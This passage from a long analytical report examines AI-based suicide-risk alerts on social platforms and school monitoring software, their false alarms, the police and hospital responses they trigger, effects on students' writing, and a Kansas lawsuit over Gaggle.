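About 3,000 people signed up within days, which put more than 1.6 million accounts under watch, or over 500 per subscriber. Digiday, citing The Register, reports that only 4 percent of flagged tweets had been validated as genuine. If all the others were false alarms, there were 24 for every correct alert. But the app relied on subscribers to say whether an alert was right, so if the 4 percent came from their feedback, some of the other alerts may have gone unrated.

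The protests were about consent and safety as well as accuracy. Samaritans had not told the people it monitored or asked their consent, and anyone who followed them could subscribe to alerts. A petition warned that the app would show stalkers and bullies when their targets were "especially down". A correct alert does more harm than a false one in such a case, so a more accurate algorithm would have made the app more dangerous. Some users also said they would stop tweeting openly about their mental health.

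Samaritans suspended Radar after nine days, apologized, and closed it permanently in March 2015. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had assessed the app in a letter to the charity dated December 19, 2014. A blogger obtained the letter through a freedom of information request and published it in *ICO* (2015), which reports that Radar failed to comply with the Data Protection Act.

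Facebook's system avoids Radar's worst flaw by sending alerts to trained staff rather than to any subscriber who follows the person posting. A false alarm is less likely to get past these reviewers, but it is more serious if it does, because they can call the police. Radar's subscribers could do that only if they knew where the person was.

### Reports by users and alerts to parents

Other platforms have relied more on their users. In 2017, people could report worrying posts on Twitter, Pinterest and YouTube, according to Scientific American. Halsband and Heinrichs write that Twitter still used no AI to find such posts in 2022. By then, independent researchers had built SAIPH, a tool for public tweets that they said could identify people at high risk of developing suicidal thoughts within ten days. They tested it partly on regional suicide rates and on the tweets of celebrities who had died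 by suicide. Neither of these tests measured how many ordinary users it would wrongly flag.

In February 2026, Meta announced that Instagram would alert parents if their child repeatedly tried to search for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short time (*New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support*, 2026). The alerts started in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, and Meta extended them to the EU, Brazil and India in May and to the rest of the world by August 13. They go only to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools, and Meta notified both parents and teenagers in advance. Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Meta made the announcement while it was in the middle of two trials, one of which concerned whether tech companies are responsible for harm to children.

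Meta is unusually open about false alarms here, acknowledging that it "may sometimes notify parents when there may not be real cause for concern" and that too many needless alerts would make all of them less useful. It says it analyzed search behavior, consulted its expert advisers and chose a threshold that errs on the side of caution, "a few searches within a short period of time". It has not published the number of searches, the length of the period, how many alerts it has sent or how many parents found them useful.

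Requiring several searches before sending an alert prevents a false positive when a teenager looks up "suicide" once after hearing about a death. It is much less effective at preventing false positives from schoolwork, because the terms that count include the words "suicide" and "self-harm" on their own, and someone researching a class presentation is likely to search for several of them within minutes. A teenager in danger who searches only once, or whose parents do not use supervision, triggers no alert.

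These alerts go to parents rather than the police, and Meta includes expert advice on how to start the conversation. A needless alert does little harm in many families, but it may do serious harm to a teenager whose parents are the reason for the searches. In its announcement, Meta did not mention any human review before parents are alerted. Meta said in February that it was building similar alerts about teenagers' conversations with its AI.

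### Whether a company should do this

*Ethics and artificial intelligence* (Pawson, Muriello and colleagues, 2018), an academic paper by Facebook staff, makes the ethical case for the system. It sets out the competing values behind their product decisions and how they balanced them. They argue partly that Facebook was well placed to act. Kennedy and Ramirez quote them as saying that several suicide prevention institutions had come to the company and "highlighted our unique position to help tackle this problem". Friends are already on the platform and can respond within minutes, and many people write there what they would not tell a doctor.

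*Ethics, transparency, and public health at the intersection of innovation*, a 2019 medical journal commentary by Barnett and Torous, raised the concern that being able to reach people does not show that the help works. The commentary praised Facebook's effort as innovative but argued that the program should meet the standards of clinical research, including outside review and informed consent. Torous doubted that the average user even knew the screening existed, according to CBS News' *Facebook Screens Posts For Suicide Risk, And Health Experts Have Concerns*. Davis replied that getting help to people quickly was crucial and that the company was committed to being more transparent.

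The need for speed justifies not asking for consent during a crisis, but it doesn't justify failing to ask beforehand or skipping outside review of the program. David Magnus, a biomedical ethicist at Stanford, pointed out that US rules on research ethics and medical privacy mostly don't cover tech companies, so Facebook could run what was effectively a public health screening program without the oversight a hospital would need.

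Marks agrees about the secrecy but wants less detection. In his journal article, he lists harms that can follow a false alarm, including stigma, confrontations with police and forced hospitalization. According to Advisory Board (2019), one woman had to go to a hospital for an evaluation after Facebook contacted the police, even though she said she was not suicidal. Abroad, a report could also expose someone to prosecution. Marks notes that Singapore, where Facebook had its Asia-Pacific headquarters, could at the time punish a suicide attempt with up to a year in prison.

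Marks also questions psychiatric researcher Greg Simon's comparison of false positives in suicide prediction to those of a car's blind-spot warning. A driver who heeds a false warning only waits a moment before changing lanes. Marks accepts the comparison when the response is a referral to counseling, but not when it is a police visit. He therefore proposes that companies prioritize "soft-touch" responses, let users opt out, and have independent committees monitor the results.

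Barnett and Torous had also suggested that Facebook model each user's risk over time, to correct errors that come from comparing everyone with the general population. Marks replied in The Regulatory Review that this would create a permanent mental health profile of every user and would not solve the real problem, that Facebook does not know who went on to attempt suicide. He is right that more posts cannot make up for not knowing who attempted suicide. But his preferred remedy, training on real suicide data, would require someone to link posts to medical or death records, which is also a serious intrusion on privacy. Marks would limit monitoring to narrow cases, such as livestreamed attempts, where the danger is visible and little prediction is needed.

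Halsband and Heinrichs ask whether Facebook has a duty to look for suicidal users. They start from a standard account in medical ethics, which says a person must rescue someone facing serious harm if the rescuer's action is needed and likely to work, the burden on the rescuer is not significant, and the benefit outweighs that burden. A passerby who finds a stranger about to attempt suicide meets these conditions. A company whose maintenance cameras happen to show someone in danger must call for help, but it need not install better cameras and watch them day and night. By the same reasoning, they argue, Facebook must alert the authorities to cases it becomes aware of but has no duty to search for them.

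Their argument about cost is the weakest step. They say that nobody can expect private companies in general to bear such an expense, but the condition concerns the burden on the particular rescuer, in this case Facebook, which was already paying for the system. The argument will not persuade anyone who thinks that very rich companies have greater duties.

Halsband and Heinrichs are more useful on the question of who is entitled to help. Doctors and rescue workers who override a person's wishes must follow confidentiality rules and choose the least restrictive option that works. Halsband and Heinrichs would hold Facebook to similar rules and require an independent evaluation of its algorithms, including whether they produce more false alarms for some groups than for others. A public authority could do the evaluation, as with new medicines, so Facebook would not have to publish the details,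 which answers Davis's worry about people gaming the system. Halsband and Heinrichs also criticize the EU for an all-or-nothing position and argue that governments have a duty to create conditions under which suicide detection could be acceptable.

Halsband and Heinrichs assume that many suicide attempts stem from illness and are not autonomous choices. Kennedy and Ramirez reply that this is not always so, that cultures disagree about when others may intervene, and that using one algorithm worldwide imposes a largely Western view on everyone. Accuracy tests cannot resolve this objection. It has some force against sending police to a terminally ill person who has written about wanting to die, but much less against showing that person a helpline number, which they can ignore. A reviewer with a few minutes and a single post also cannot tell a settled decision from a passing crisis, and if the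 reviewer wrongly assumes the decision is settled, the person may die.

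## When an alert brings police or a hospital

When a school, monitoring company or platform calls the police, an officer has to decide what to do next, usually without having read any of the person's other messages. In 2018, Facebook called police in an Ohio town about a local woman. She had posted that day that she would kill herself when she got home, according to KFF Health News' *How Facebook Has Become One Of The World’s Largest Suicide Screening*. When the police found her, she said she wasn't having suicidal thoughts, but they made her go to a hospital for screening, Advisory Board reports.

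Her post was explicit enough to trigger an alert at any sensible threshold. It is unknown whether the alert was a false alarm. She may never have meant what she wrote, may have changed her mind on the way home, or may not have wanted to tell a police officer the truth. The officer could not tell which was true, and taking her to a hospital was the choice nobody would blame him for.

### What the officer knows and can do

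Officers sometimes learn a lot before they arrive. In Rock Hill, South Carolina, a Facebook employee watching a man's live video stayed on the phone with the 911 dispatcher, described what he was doing and gave his latitude and longitude, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Facebook & Suicide Prevention*. A school alert is usually about something the student typed earlier, and the officer may hear only a summary from the counselor who calls. Alerts can also bypass the counselor. When GoGuardian launched Beacon, it said schools could set up after-hours alerts to notify parents and emergency responders.

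In Connecticut, police woke a girl over a poem she had written years earlier. If the officers had known that before they set out, a phone call to her parents might have been enough. Anyone who calls the police about a piece of writing should give them the exact words, the date it was written and, if known, what it was for.

An officer who responds to an alert can talk to the person and leave, persuade them to go to a hospital, or in some circumstances force them to go. Every US state allows involuntary hospitalization, but states differ on who can start the process. In Pennsylvania, a relative who wants someone evaluated must first get a county official's approval, but a police officer can bring the person in without it, according to *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025). A physician in the emergency department then decides whether to hold the person for up to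 five days.

Florida's Baker Act allows the authorities to require a mental health examination of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others, even if that person refuses. A police officer or a clinician can start the first hold, which lasts up to 72 hours, and a longer one has to go through the courts. Pim Welle, one of the three researchers, told the psychiatrist Awais Aftab in *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report* that these rules are why Florida has one of the country's highest commitment rates, at more than 900 per 100,000 people a year, compared with an estimated 357 nationally.

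If a school's police officer signs the Baker Act paperwork, police must drive the student to the nearest hospital or other receiving facility, according to Nova Southeastern University's *Florida School Toolkit for K-12 Educators to Prevent Suicide*. A school can instead bring in a mobile crisis team, mental health workers who travel to the person, to assess the student and arrange transport. Practice varies considerably by county.

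A doctor may not catch the errors that the software, the counselor and the officer let through. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, physicians hospitalized 78 percent of the people they evaluated for the first time, and 46 of the 424 physicians hospitalized everyone. Many of these patients were seriously ill, so the high rate does not by itself show that the physicians were wrong. But one doctor told Welle that he "rarely" felt certain of his decision at the end of an examination.

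Everyone who handles an alert also has the same reason to be cautious. According to Reason, the counselor in the poem case told the girl's mother that she felt she had to call the police because she could not have forgiven herself if the girl had come to harm. Hospital administrators told Emanuel and colleagues that the community often presses physicians to hospitalize people. A false alarm may therefore be harder to stop once it reaches an emergency room than while a school counselor is still reviewing it.

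### How often alerts lead to police or a hospital

The clearest count comes from Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 students. In school board meetings that Lurye reviewed, officers said the district's school safety program had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations under the Baker Act.

About one in seven of the 500 alerts ended in a hospital. That share is not the program's positive predictive value, because officers may start holds for students who aren't in danger and leave at home some who are. The published total also doesn't separate suicide alerts from others. If half of the 500 were about bullying or weapons, the share of suicide alerts that ended in a hospital would be closer to two in seven.

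The Polk figure is fewer than 18 hospitalizations per 100,000 students a year, about a fiftieth of Florida's overall commitment rate. Most people who undergo a Baker Act examination are not sent there because of an alert. In the 2021–22 school year, officials counted 4,844 students taken from Florida campuses for involuntary examination, some of them more than once, according to WUSF (2022). The count excludes examinations that began elsewhere, so it would not include a student police took from home after a nighttime alert.

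The most widely quoted national figure comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group that surveyed 1,008 teachers of grades 6 to 10 in May and June 2022. Its August summary, *Hidden Harms* (2022), says that 44 percent of teachers report that monitoring "has led to students being contacted by law enforcement". A CDT brief from November words the same result differently, saying that 44 percent "know of a student who has been contacted by law enforcement" because of monitoring.

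In either version, the 44 percent is a share of teachers, not students, and it doesn't measure how often police made contact. In a school with 50 teachers, a single visit that 22 of them heard about would give the same percentage. The figure also covers alerts of every kind, including threats and suspected crimes.

The two documents differ more on the group's other police figure. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's slides, 37 percent of the 427 teachers whose schools monitor students after hours said that an outside public safety body, such as the local police, follows up on those alerts. The November brief gives 37 percent as the share of all teachers whose schools use monitoring. The survey included 897 such teachers, so by the slides' count the share would be about 18 percent. In Baltimore, for example, police answered the GoGuardian alerts that came in after school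 hours.

In later figures from the same group, reported by LAist, 53 percent of special education teachers and 46 percent of teachers at schools with many low-income students said their schools shared data with police after hours. These figures cover only those teachers, so they don't show whether the practice has grown since 2022. The group's 2025 report, *Hand in Hand*, still calls monitoring "ubiquitous" and says its harms persist.

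The best-known arrest that followed a school alert was over a joke about killing people, not a suicide risk. In August 2023, Gaggle's software flagged the offensive joke, which a 13-year-old in Tennessee had made in a chat on her school account. Police arrested her that morning, and her mother told Lurye that they strip-searched the girl and kept her in a cell overnight. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the product as intended.

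The Tennessee alert was about danger to other people, which police handle as a possible crime. A suicide alert may lead to a forced examination but is not an accusation, so the case is poor evidence of what happens after a suicide alert. The two kinds of alert overlap in practice, because the same software raises both and the same officers may respond.

### Harm to the people police visit

The father of the girl who wrote the poem complained of "people with guns" arriving at the family's home at night, according to Reason. His daughter was in no danger, but the visit shook her. A main finding of the Center for Democracy and Technology's interviews with parents about monitoring (2023) was that the response to an alert can harm students. Interviews can show that such harm happens, but not how often.

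The most serious risk is that a visit ends in injury or death. According to Advisory Board, experts feared that Facebook's calls could lead to shootings or push someone toward suicide. None of the visits described here ended that way, but there are too few of them to rule out a rare outcome. Facebook made 3,500 reports to emergency responders in a year. If one in 1,000 had ended in a serious injury, three or four people would have been hurt, and Facebook might not have known because it seldom learned how welfare checks ended.

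A forced examination can be frightening even if nobody is hurt. The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a civil rights organization that has helped bring a lawsuit over the practice, says that police take thousands of Florida children a year from their classrooms to psychiatric facilities, in handcuffs and sometimes over their parents' objections. Sam Boyd, one of its lawyers, told Lurye that a very high number of children remember the examination as traumatic rather than helpful, but he gave no percentage. Emanuel and colleagues cite a study in which patients who felt coerced into a hospital stay were more likely to attempt suicide afterward, although sicker patients may also face more coercion.

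A suicidal teenager who told a counselor the truth and ended up in the back of a police car may, with good reason, say she is fine the next time someone asks.

These harms probably fall more heavily on students with disabilities. In the 2022 teacher survey, 50 percent of special education teachers said monitoring had led police to contact a student, compared with 37 percent of other teachers. Education Week (2023) reports a similar gap a year later. Special education teachers may know more about their students' lives, which could explain part of the gap, but the Florida cases suggest that disability itself matters. Under state law, schools should not use the Baker Act on students with developmental disabilities, but Center for Health Journalism's *Committed* describes a girl with global developmental delay whose school used it on her. An attorney for Disability Rights Florida said that children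 like her undergo Baker Act examinations because of behavior that is part of their disability.

Between the 2016 and 2020 school years, the Palm Beach County school district started at least 1,216 involuntary examinations, including 252 of elementary school students, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *D.P., et. al. v. School Board of Palm Beach County, et al*. These examinations began in many ways, and the count does not separate out those that followed a software alert. Five students with disabilities and their parents sued the district.

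The evidence on race is less direct. The SPLC argues in *SPLC Report Examines Excessive Use of Florida’s Mental Health Law on Children* that misuse of the law harms Black and Brown children in particular. In Allegheny County, Black people made up 28 percent of the adults whom physicians evaluated but 13.5 percent of the population. Differences in illness, unequal access to earlier care, and bias in decisions to call the authorities could each explain some of that gap. Monitoring software can widen it because Black, Hispanic and low-income students rely more on school devices, so the software scans more of what they write.

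### Whether forced hospitalization helps in judgment-call cases

Forced hospitalization would be easier to accept after a doubtful alert if it reliably protected people. This is difficult to test because doctors tend to hospitalize the patients most at risk, and a trial that hospitalized people by force at random would be unethical. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy used Allegheny County's records to get around this problem.

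In emergency departments there, the next available physician takes the most urgent waiting case, and the evaluation must happen within two hours. Patients are therefore assigned to physicians almost at random. Physicians near the low end of the range hospitalize 64 percent of the people they evaluate, compared with 93 percent for those near the high end.

Suppose 1,000 patients see physicians who hospitalize less often, and another 1,000 see physicians who hospitalize more often. The first group has 640 hospitalizations and the second has 930, but the patients should otherwise be alike. If three more people die in the second group, the most likely cause is the additional hospitalizations, at a rate of about one death per 100 of the extra 290. Economists call this an instrumental variables design. It measures the effect of hospitalization on "judgment calls", the people whom some physicians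 would hospitalize and others would send home. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that 43 percent of the people evaluated were judgment calls.

The study covered 16,630 first evaluations of adults aged 18 to 64 between 2014 and 2023. The outcomes below are for the three months after each evaluation.

| Outcome in judgment-call cases | If released | If hospitalized |
|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% |
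| Charge for a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% |

Hospitalization nearly doubled both risks it is meant to reduce. It also cut average earnings in the following quarter by $1,128, about 19 percent of what employed patients had earned before, and led more people to use homeless shelters for the first time. Patients did not use significantly more outpatient care afterward. Emanuel and colleagues suggest that losing work and housing may explain the harm. This can be only part of the explanation, because people who stayed five days or less had no significant loss of earnings, but their risk of death still rose.

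The writer Freddie deBoer criticized the study in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*. He mistakenly describes judgment calls as patients on whom two doctors disagreed. Each patient saw only one evaluating physician, and nobody can identify which patients were judgment calls. The researchers can estimate only the group's size and average outcomes.

Aftab also objected that doctors do not see patients at random. Welle replied that the claim of random assignment applies only within a given hospital shift, and that patients' recorded characteristics did not predict how inclined their physician was to hospitalize. That is a good answer, but Welle's reply about sample size is weaker. He says that if the sample were too small, the results would not be statistically significant. But when an outcome is as rare as death within three months, the estimates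 that reach significance tend to be too large, so the direction of the effect is more credible than the reported doubling.

The study's most important limit for school alerts is that it left out everyone under 18, because parents often share in the decision about a child. It covers one county, where hospitalization rates were high in the years after a former patient's fatal shooting at a psychiatric hospital, and it is a working paper with preliminary results. It also counts suicides and overdoses together, and only about half of the patients had reportedly attempted suicide. Liberty Street Economics' *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025) notes that the study had too few patients referred by police to draw separate conclusions about them.

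The comparison is between people who were hospitalized and people who went home after an evaluation. Both groups had already gone to the emergency department, so the main result doesn't measure the harm of a welfare check itself. It also doesn't apply to people whom every physician would hospitalize, and *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for “A Danger to Self and Others”* warns against concluding that all involuntary hospitalizations do more harm than good.

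### Why a lower threshold adds judgment calls

If a platform requests a welfare check on everyone who scores above 0.9 and then lowers the cutoff to 0.7, the change adds only people who score between 0.7 and 0.9, whose messages are on average more ambiguous. The company therefore can't justify the lower cutoff by citing rescues of people who scored above 0.9, because the higher cutoff would also have found them.

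Officers will leave many of the added people at home after a short talk, and a few will turn out to be in obvious danger. Cases that physicians disagree about will probably be more common among those who reach an emergency room than among people with the highest scores. In Allegheny County, hospitalization did harm in such cases.

The comparison is inexact because the physicians had a patient in front of them, while the software has only text, and someone whose message looked ambiguous may be plainly suicidal in person. Even so, the study undermines the usual defense of a low threshold, which is that a needless hospital stay means a few unpleasant days while a missed case means a death. If hospitalization raises the risk of death in doubtful cases, a low threshold may also lead to deaths.

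### The case for sending someone

In Rock Hill, the police reached the man on the live video in time and took him for an involuntary evaluation. Other people could have seen the video, but Facebook could supply his coordinates. In the Neosho rescue described earlier, the girl had already begun an attempt when an officer woke her mother. A counselor's appointment the next morning would have been too late for either of them. Facebook's spokeswoman told The New York Times that the company had decided to err on the side of getting help to people "as soon as possible", which is the right choice in cases like these.

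Both cases involved strong evidence of immediate danger. They support sending police when nobody else can get there and a person is attempting suicide or says they will within hours, but not when the alert is about an old poem.

Since RAND found no record of how such responses turn out, the choice of responder has to depend mainly on what each can do.

| Responder | Main advantage | Main weakness |
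|---|---|---|
| School counselor | Knows the student and can ask about the text | Usually off duty at night |
| Parent | Often in the same house | May not answer, or may be part of the problem |
| 988, the US crisis line | Trained counselors at any hour | The person has to be willing to talk |
| Mobile crisis team | Can assess someone in person without an armed officer | May be far away or unavailable |
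| Police | Can reach most addresses day or night | Can frighten or injure, and can force an examination |

A parent is usually the best person to call at night. LAist reports that the mother of one ninth grader told the Center for Democracy and Technology that police learned of her son's alert before she did and questioned him. A parent can often identify a false alarm within a minute, and can stay with the child until help comes if the alert is real. The exception is a student who is afraid of her parents. In the 2022 survey, 13 percent of students said that monitoring had revealed their own or an acquaintance's sexual orientation or gender identity without consent, so a school should consider what a call home will disclose.

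The SPLC's report *Costly and Cruel* recommends that Florida require a parent's consent before anyone starts a Baker Act examination and make mobile crisis teams a full part of the response. Requiring consent would have prevented some of the worst cases, but a strict rule would fail when no parent answers. The Neosho counselor, for example, had been unable to reach a student's parents before driving to the house and, according to The Pitch, helping to put services in place.

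A school can't count on a counselor to respond to alerts every night. The Future of Privacy Forum (2021), a think tank, says schools should decide how they will respond to alerts, and make sure they have enough mental health staff, before they buy the software. Many seem to have bought it first. In the 2022 survey, 77 percent of teachers at schools with monitoring thought their school responded effectively to alerts during the day, but 60 percent thought so after hours. Among teachers at schools that monitor after hours, 37 percent said a public safety body followed up on those alerts, while 16 percent named a health or social services agency.

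A school with a written response plan can choose who responds based on what the student wrote. The essay about the grandfather mentions no suicide plan or time, so a counselor can talk to the girl on Monday. If she had written that she would not be alive by morning, someone should phone her parents at once and keep trying while a colleague asks whether a crisis team can get there. If neither her parents nor a crisis team can reach her quickly, the school should call the police, tell them exactly what she wrote and when, and explain that she is a child who may need help and has not threatened anyone else.

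## What monitoring does to students' writing

Suppose the counselor's talk on Monday goes well, and the girl who wrote about her grandfather turns out to be fine. She has still learned that what she writes at home on a Sunday evening can reach adults she didn't mean it for. The next time her English class writes personal essays, she may describe the stool and leave out her grandfather. This is a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful speech, reading or help-seeking because they expect someone to be watching.

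A student who wants to avoid an alert can drop the subject or write about it where the school can't see. If the subject is her own despair, she may also stop asking for help. Correct alerts can have the same effects. If the girl had been suicidal, she and her friends would still have learned that the school monitors their accounts.

Even with more accurate software, some students would therefore still hold back in their writing. In the hypothetical district of 10,000 students, software with 99 percent specificity wrongly flags about 100. If half the students hold back, each of those 5,000 is harmed far less than a girl whom police wake at night over an old poem, but they outnumber the wrongly flagged students 50 to 1. Raising the threshold may not help much either, because students don't know where it is and go by what happened to their classmates. False alarms still make the effect worse,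 since students learn from each one that another harmless subject is risky.

### Students whose work the software flagged

Gaggle had flagged about one in four students at the Vancouver School of Arts and Academics. The principal's office called in one sophomore after she wrote a short story with a mildly violent scene. She told Bryan and Lurye that she was glad the school was being safe but that it could be "a bit much".

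In Lawrence, Natasha Torkzaban, a 2024 graduate, said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* (2025). A student who hears that story has reason to avoid writing about mental health in her own application and to refuse to help a friend with a draft.

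Torkzaban also told a reporter that on her last day of school an administrator handed her something she had written as a freshman and said it had been "Gaggled". The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school board’s spyware renewal leaves student journalists’ concerns unresolved* reports that students at her school had turned the company's name into a verb. Staff called students in over things as trivial as a PDF of *Romeo and Juliet*, and security officers sometimes escorted them to the office.

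Soon after the Lawrence district switched on Gaggle in November 2023, the software mistakenly flagged students' photographs and other artwork as nudity and removed the files from their accounts. Many of the images didn't even break the school dress code, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence journalism students convince district to reverse course on AI surveillance*. The students say they discovered the loss only by comparing their school accounts with personal backups, and that one of them had to describe every image in her portfolio to administrators. It took months to get the work back. These alerts don't show how well Gaggle detects suicide risk, but a student who has lost a portfolio will probably keep later work outside the school account.

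The student journalists also worried because their notes could include confidential sources and criticism of the officials who received the alerts. After five months of argument, the district agreed in April 2024 to exempt about 160 journalism students' devices from Gaggle's scanning. The students later alleged that the district never honored the exemption. They had also learned that Gaggle could scan a teacher's file if a student's account edited it, although administrators had told them it couldn't.

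*Public Schools’ Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) describes an Arizona high school student who typed several jokes while drafting an email about a bad grade, including one about shooting up the school. He read that joke aloud to his mother and deleted it. The principal phoned within an hour, and the school suspended him. This was a threat alert, but a student who types a despairing sentence and then deletes it may be using the same kind of software. If deleted drafts can have consequences, students can avoid the risk only by not typing such sentences at all.

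None of these reports describes a student flagged for writing about grief, but this is only weak evidence that such flags are rare, since detectors easily confuse grief with suicide risk. The cases that became public mostly involve journalists, who know how to publicize a complaint, while a family that has just lost someone has good reasons not to contact a reporter.

### How holding back adds missed cases

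In the invented district, the software finds 40 of the 50 students in danger. Suppose a fifth of all students, including 10 of those 50, move their personal writing to private accounts that the software can't read. The software then finds 32 of the other 40, and the district misses 18 students instead of 10. False alarms also fall by a fifth, from about 100 to 80, so the share of alerts that are correct stays at 29 percent. The district sees fewer alerts and may conclude that its students are doing better.

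This assumes that students in danger hold back as often as other students. If they are more guarded, which seems likely for students who fear being hospitalized or fear their parents, the loss is larger. The Vancouver counselor who noticed students finding workarounds was describing this problem, but nobody has counted how many students do this.

Monitoring can also get in the way of a student who asks for help. When student journalists in Lawrence tested Gaggle, they found that an email from a student in crisis to a teacher never arrived if it contained the word "suicide". The message went to a Gaggle reviewer and then to school administrators, and nobody told the sender. *In loco parentis, or just plain loco* (Kautsch, 2025) describes a similar test in which Torkzaban wrote to the newspaper's adviser that she was worried about her mental health. According to the lawsuit, the adviser never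 received the message.

An administrator who reads such an email can still act on it, so the student isn't necessarily a missed case. But she chose to write to that teacher, and to her it looks as if the teacher read the message and didn't answer. She may not write again. The students also allege that Gaggle seized a student's email to his parents as recently as April 2025. A system meant to alert adults could deliver the message and also send the alert.

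The software also failed to detect some test messages about self-harm from Lawrence's student journalists, Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*.

Other students can become less watchful because they overestimate what the software monitors. Torkzaban said that some students who receive a worrying text from a friend think they needn't report it because a teacher can already see it. According to the district, Gaggle does not monitor personal devices, so nobody at the school sees a text sent between two phones. The friend's report may have been the only warning. The school can therefore miss a case even when no student is afraid to speak. Telling students plainly what the software doesn't monitor should be a fairly easy fix.

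### What surveys and studies have measured

The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Democracy and Technology. In its 2021 survey, 60 percent of students said they do not share their true thoughts or ideas online because they know they are being monitored, according to THE Journal's *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression* (2021). In 2022, about half agreed that they do not share their true thoughts or ideas because they might be monitored, Education Week reports. About 80 percent said they were more careful online.

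In its own summary of the 2022 result, the Center for Democracy and Technology says that about half of students are "not comfortable" expressing their true thoughts and feelings when they know they are being monitored. This is a weaker claim than the survey statement, because a student can be uncomfortable and still write the essay.

That statement also combines a behavior with its cause. A student who keeps her thoughts off the internet mainly because she fears her classmates' reactions can't answer it accurately. Being more careful online is also part of what schools try to teach. The figures are decent evidence that many students feel watched and believe it affects them, but the figures don't measure how much students leave unwritten or whether any of it mattered.

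The Center for Democracy and Technology's research slides also list an effect that is more worrying for suicide prevention, which is that monitored students avoid online resources that could help them. This too is based on students' own accounts. Students have some reason to be wary. In the same survey, 78 percent of teachers at schools with monitoring said it had helped identify students for discipline, and only 54 percent said it had been used to connect students with a counselor, therapist or social worker.

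Those results are now more than four years old. The Center for Democracy and Technology's latest report, *Hand in Hand* (October 2025), covers monitoring along with many other uses of technology. It draws on surveys of 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12, 1,018 parents and 806 teachers.

There is much less evidence that students changed their behavior. One student in Owasso, Oklahoma, told Bryan and Lurye that after learning about Gaggle she stopped searching for anything personal on her school Chromebook, even questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. Her account is concrete, and questions about periods have nothing to do with danger, but it comes from only one student.

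In a 2016 study of surveillance outside schools, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found a statistically significant drop in traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics after the June 2013 revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Page counts are better evidence than a survey because they don't depend on what people say about themselves. But the effect on students could be larger or smaller. A student knows the person who will call her in, which may make her more cautious, but she also has homework to hand in, which limits how much she can avoid.

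None of this research compares students' writing before and after a school starts monitoring, or at similar schools with and without it. So it doesn't show whether students write fewer stories about death, leave bereavement out of personal essays, or complain about the software but keep writing as before. A district could study part of the question without reading anyone's work by counting how many students come to a counselor on their own before and after it announces monitoring. It could then compare the change with that in a similar district. If fewer came, the district would have to weigh those lost visits against the students its alerts had found.

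### The Lawrence lawsuit

On August 1, 2025, nine current and former students sued the Lawrence school district, its board and an assistant principal in federal court. They want damages and an order to stop the monitoring.

The plaintiffs' speech claim rests on the First Amendment, which limits a public school's power to restrict what students say. They argue that the district flagged and removed lawful art and journalism and intercepted messages. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents* describes the district's response. The district argues that the flagged material wasn't protected speech because it could involve obscenity, child pornography or threats. It also says that the software only quarantined files temporarily, and that students could have used Microsoft 365, which the district provides without monitoring.

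The first argument can't justify removing a photograph that turns out to be harmless, and "temporarily" understates a removal that lasted months. The Microsoft argument is better on free speech but raises a problem for a safety program, because if any student can avoid monitoring by opening a different program, the software will mostly find those who don't know about it or don't care. Families also heard something different when they asked. According to The Lawrence Times' *Students allege open records violations in amended lawsuit*, the deputy superintendent and the board president told a parent who tried to opt his son out of Gaggle that he couldn't.

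The students base their search claim on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government, including public schools. They argue that scanning everyone's files without suspicion is a search and that taking their work is a seizure. The district answers that students had no reasonable expectation of privacy on platforms the school owns.

Part of this dispute is over whether Gaggle monitors students' own phones. The district's website says it "cannot and does not monitor personal devices", but the students say it flagged emails they sent from their phones through school Gmail accounts. Both statements can be true, because Gaggle scans accounts, whichever device a student uses. But a teenager who read the website could easily think her phone was private.

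The district also argues that the Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 permitted, and perhaps required, the monitoring. The law requires schools to block obscene or harmful content, but the students say it doesn't extend to reading everything they write.

Kautsch, a media lawyer, expects the outcome to depend largely on whether the monitoring was closely enough related to student safety to justify the intrusion. The false alarms are relevant to that test because the Lawrence district itself judged two thirds of its alerts to be nonissues. The district can point to the cases it considers real, including 31 imminent threats that it says Gaggle had identified by April 2024. A court could accept many mistaken alerts if it believed the others had saved lives.

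Home use complicates the law further. In *Mahanoy v. B.L.* (2021), the US Supreme Court sharply limited schools' power to punish off-campus speech, partly because regulating speech both on and off campus would let a school control everything a student says. Dunn thinks this gives the suspended Arizona student, whose family has sued in state court, a strong case. The ruling may help him less than Dunn suggests, because he was writing on a school laptop in a school account.

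So far, more of the rulings in the Lawrence case have concerned procedure and public records than monitoring. In a *Memorandum and Order* dated August 19, 2025, Judge Kathryn Vratil of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas declined to issue an emergency order protecting the student newspaper's coverage of the lawsuit, noting that the school district had already lifted its ban on that coverage.

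In October 2025 the district asked the court to dismiss claims because it no longer used Gaggle. It didn't mention that it had moved to ManagedMethods, a similar product, until reporters asked. The superintendent said the switch would save about $35,000 that year.

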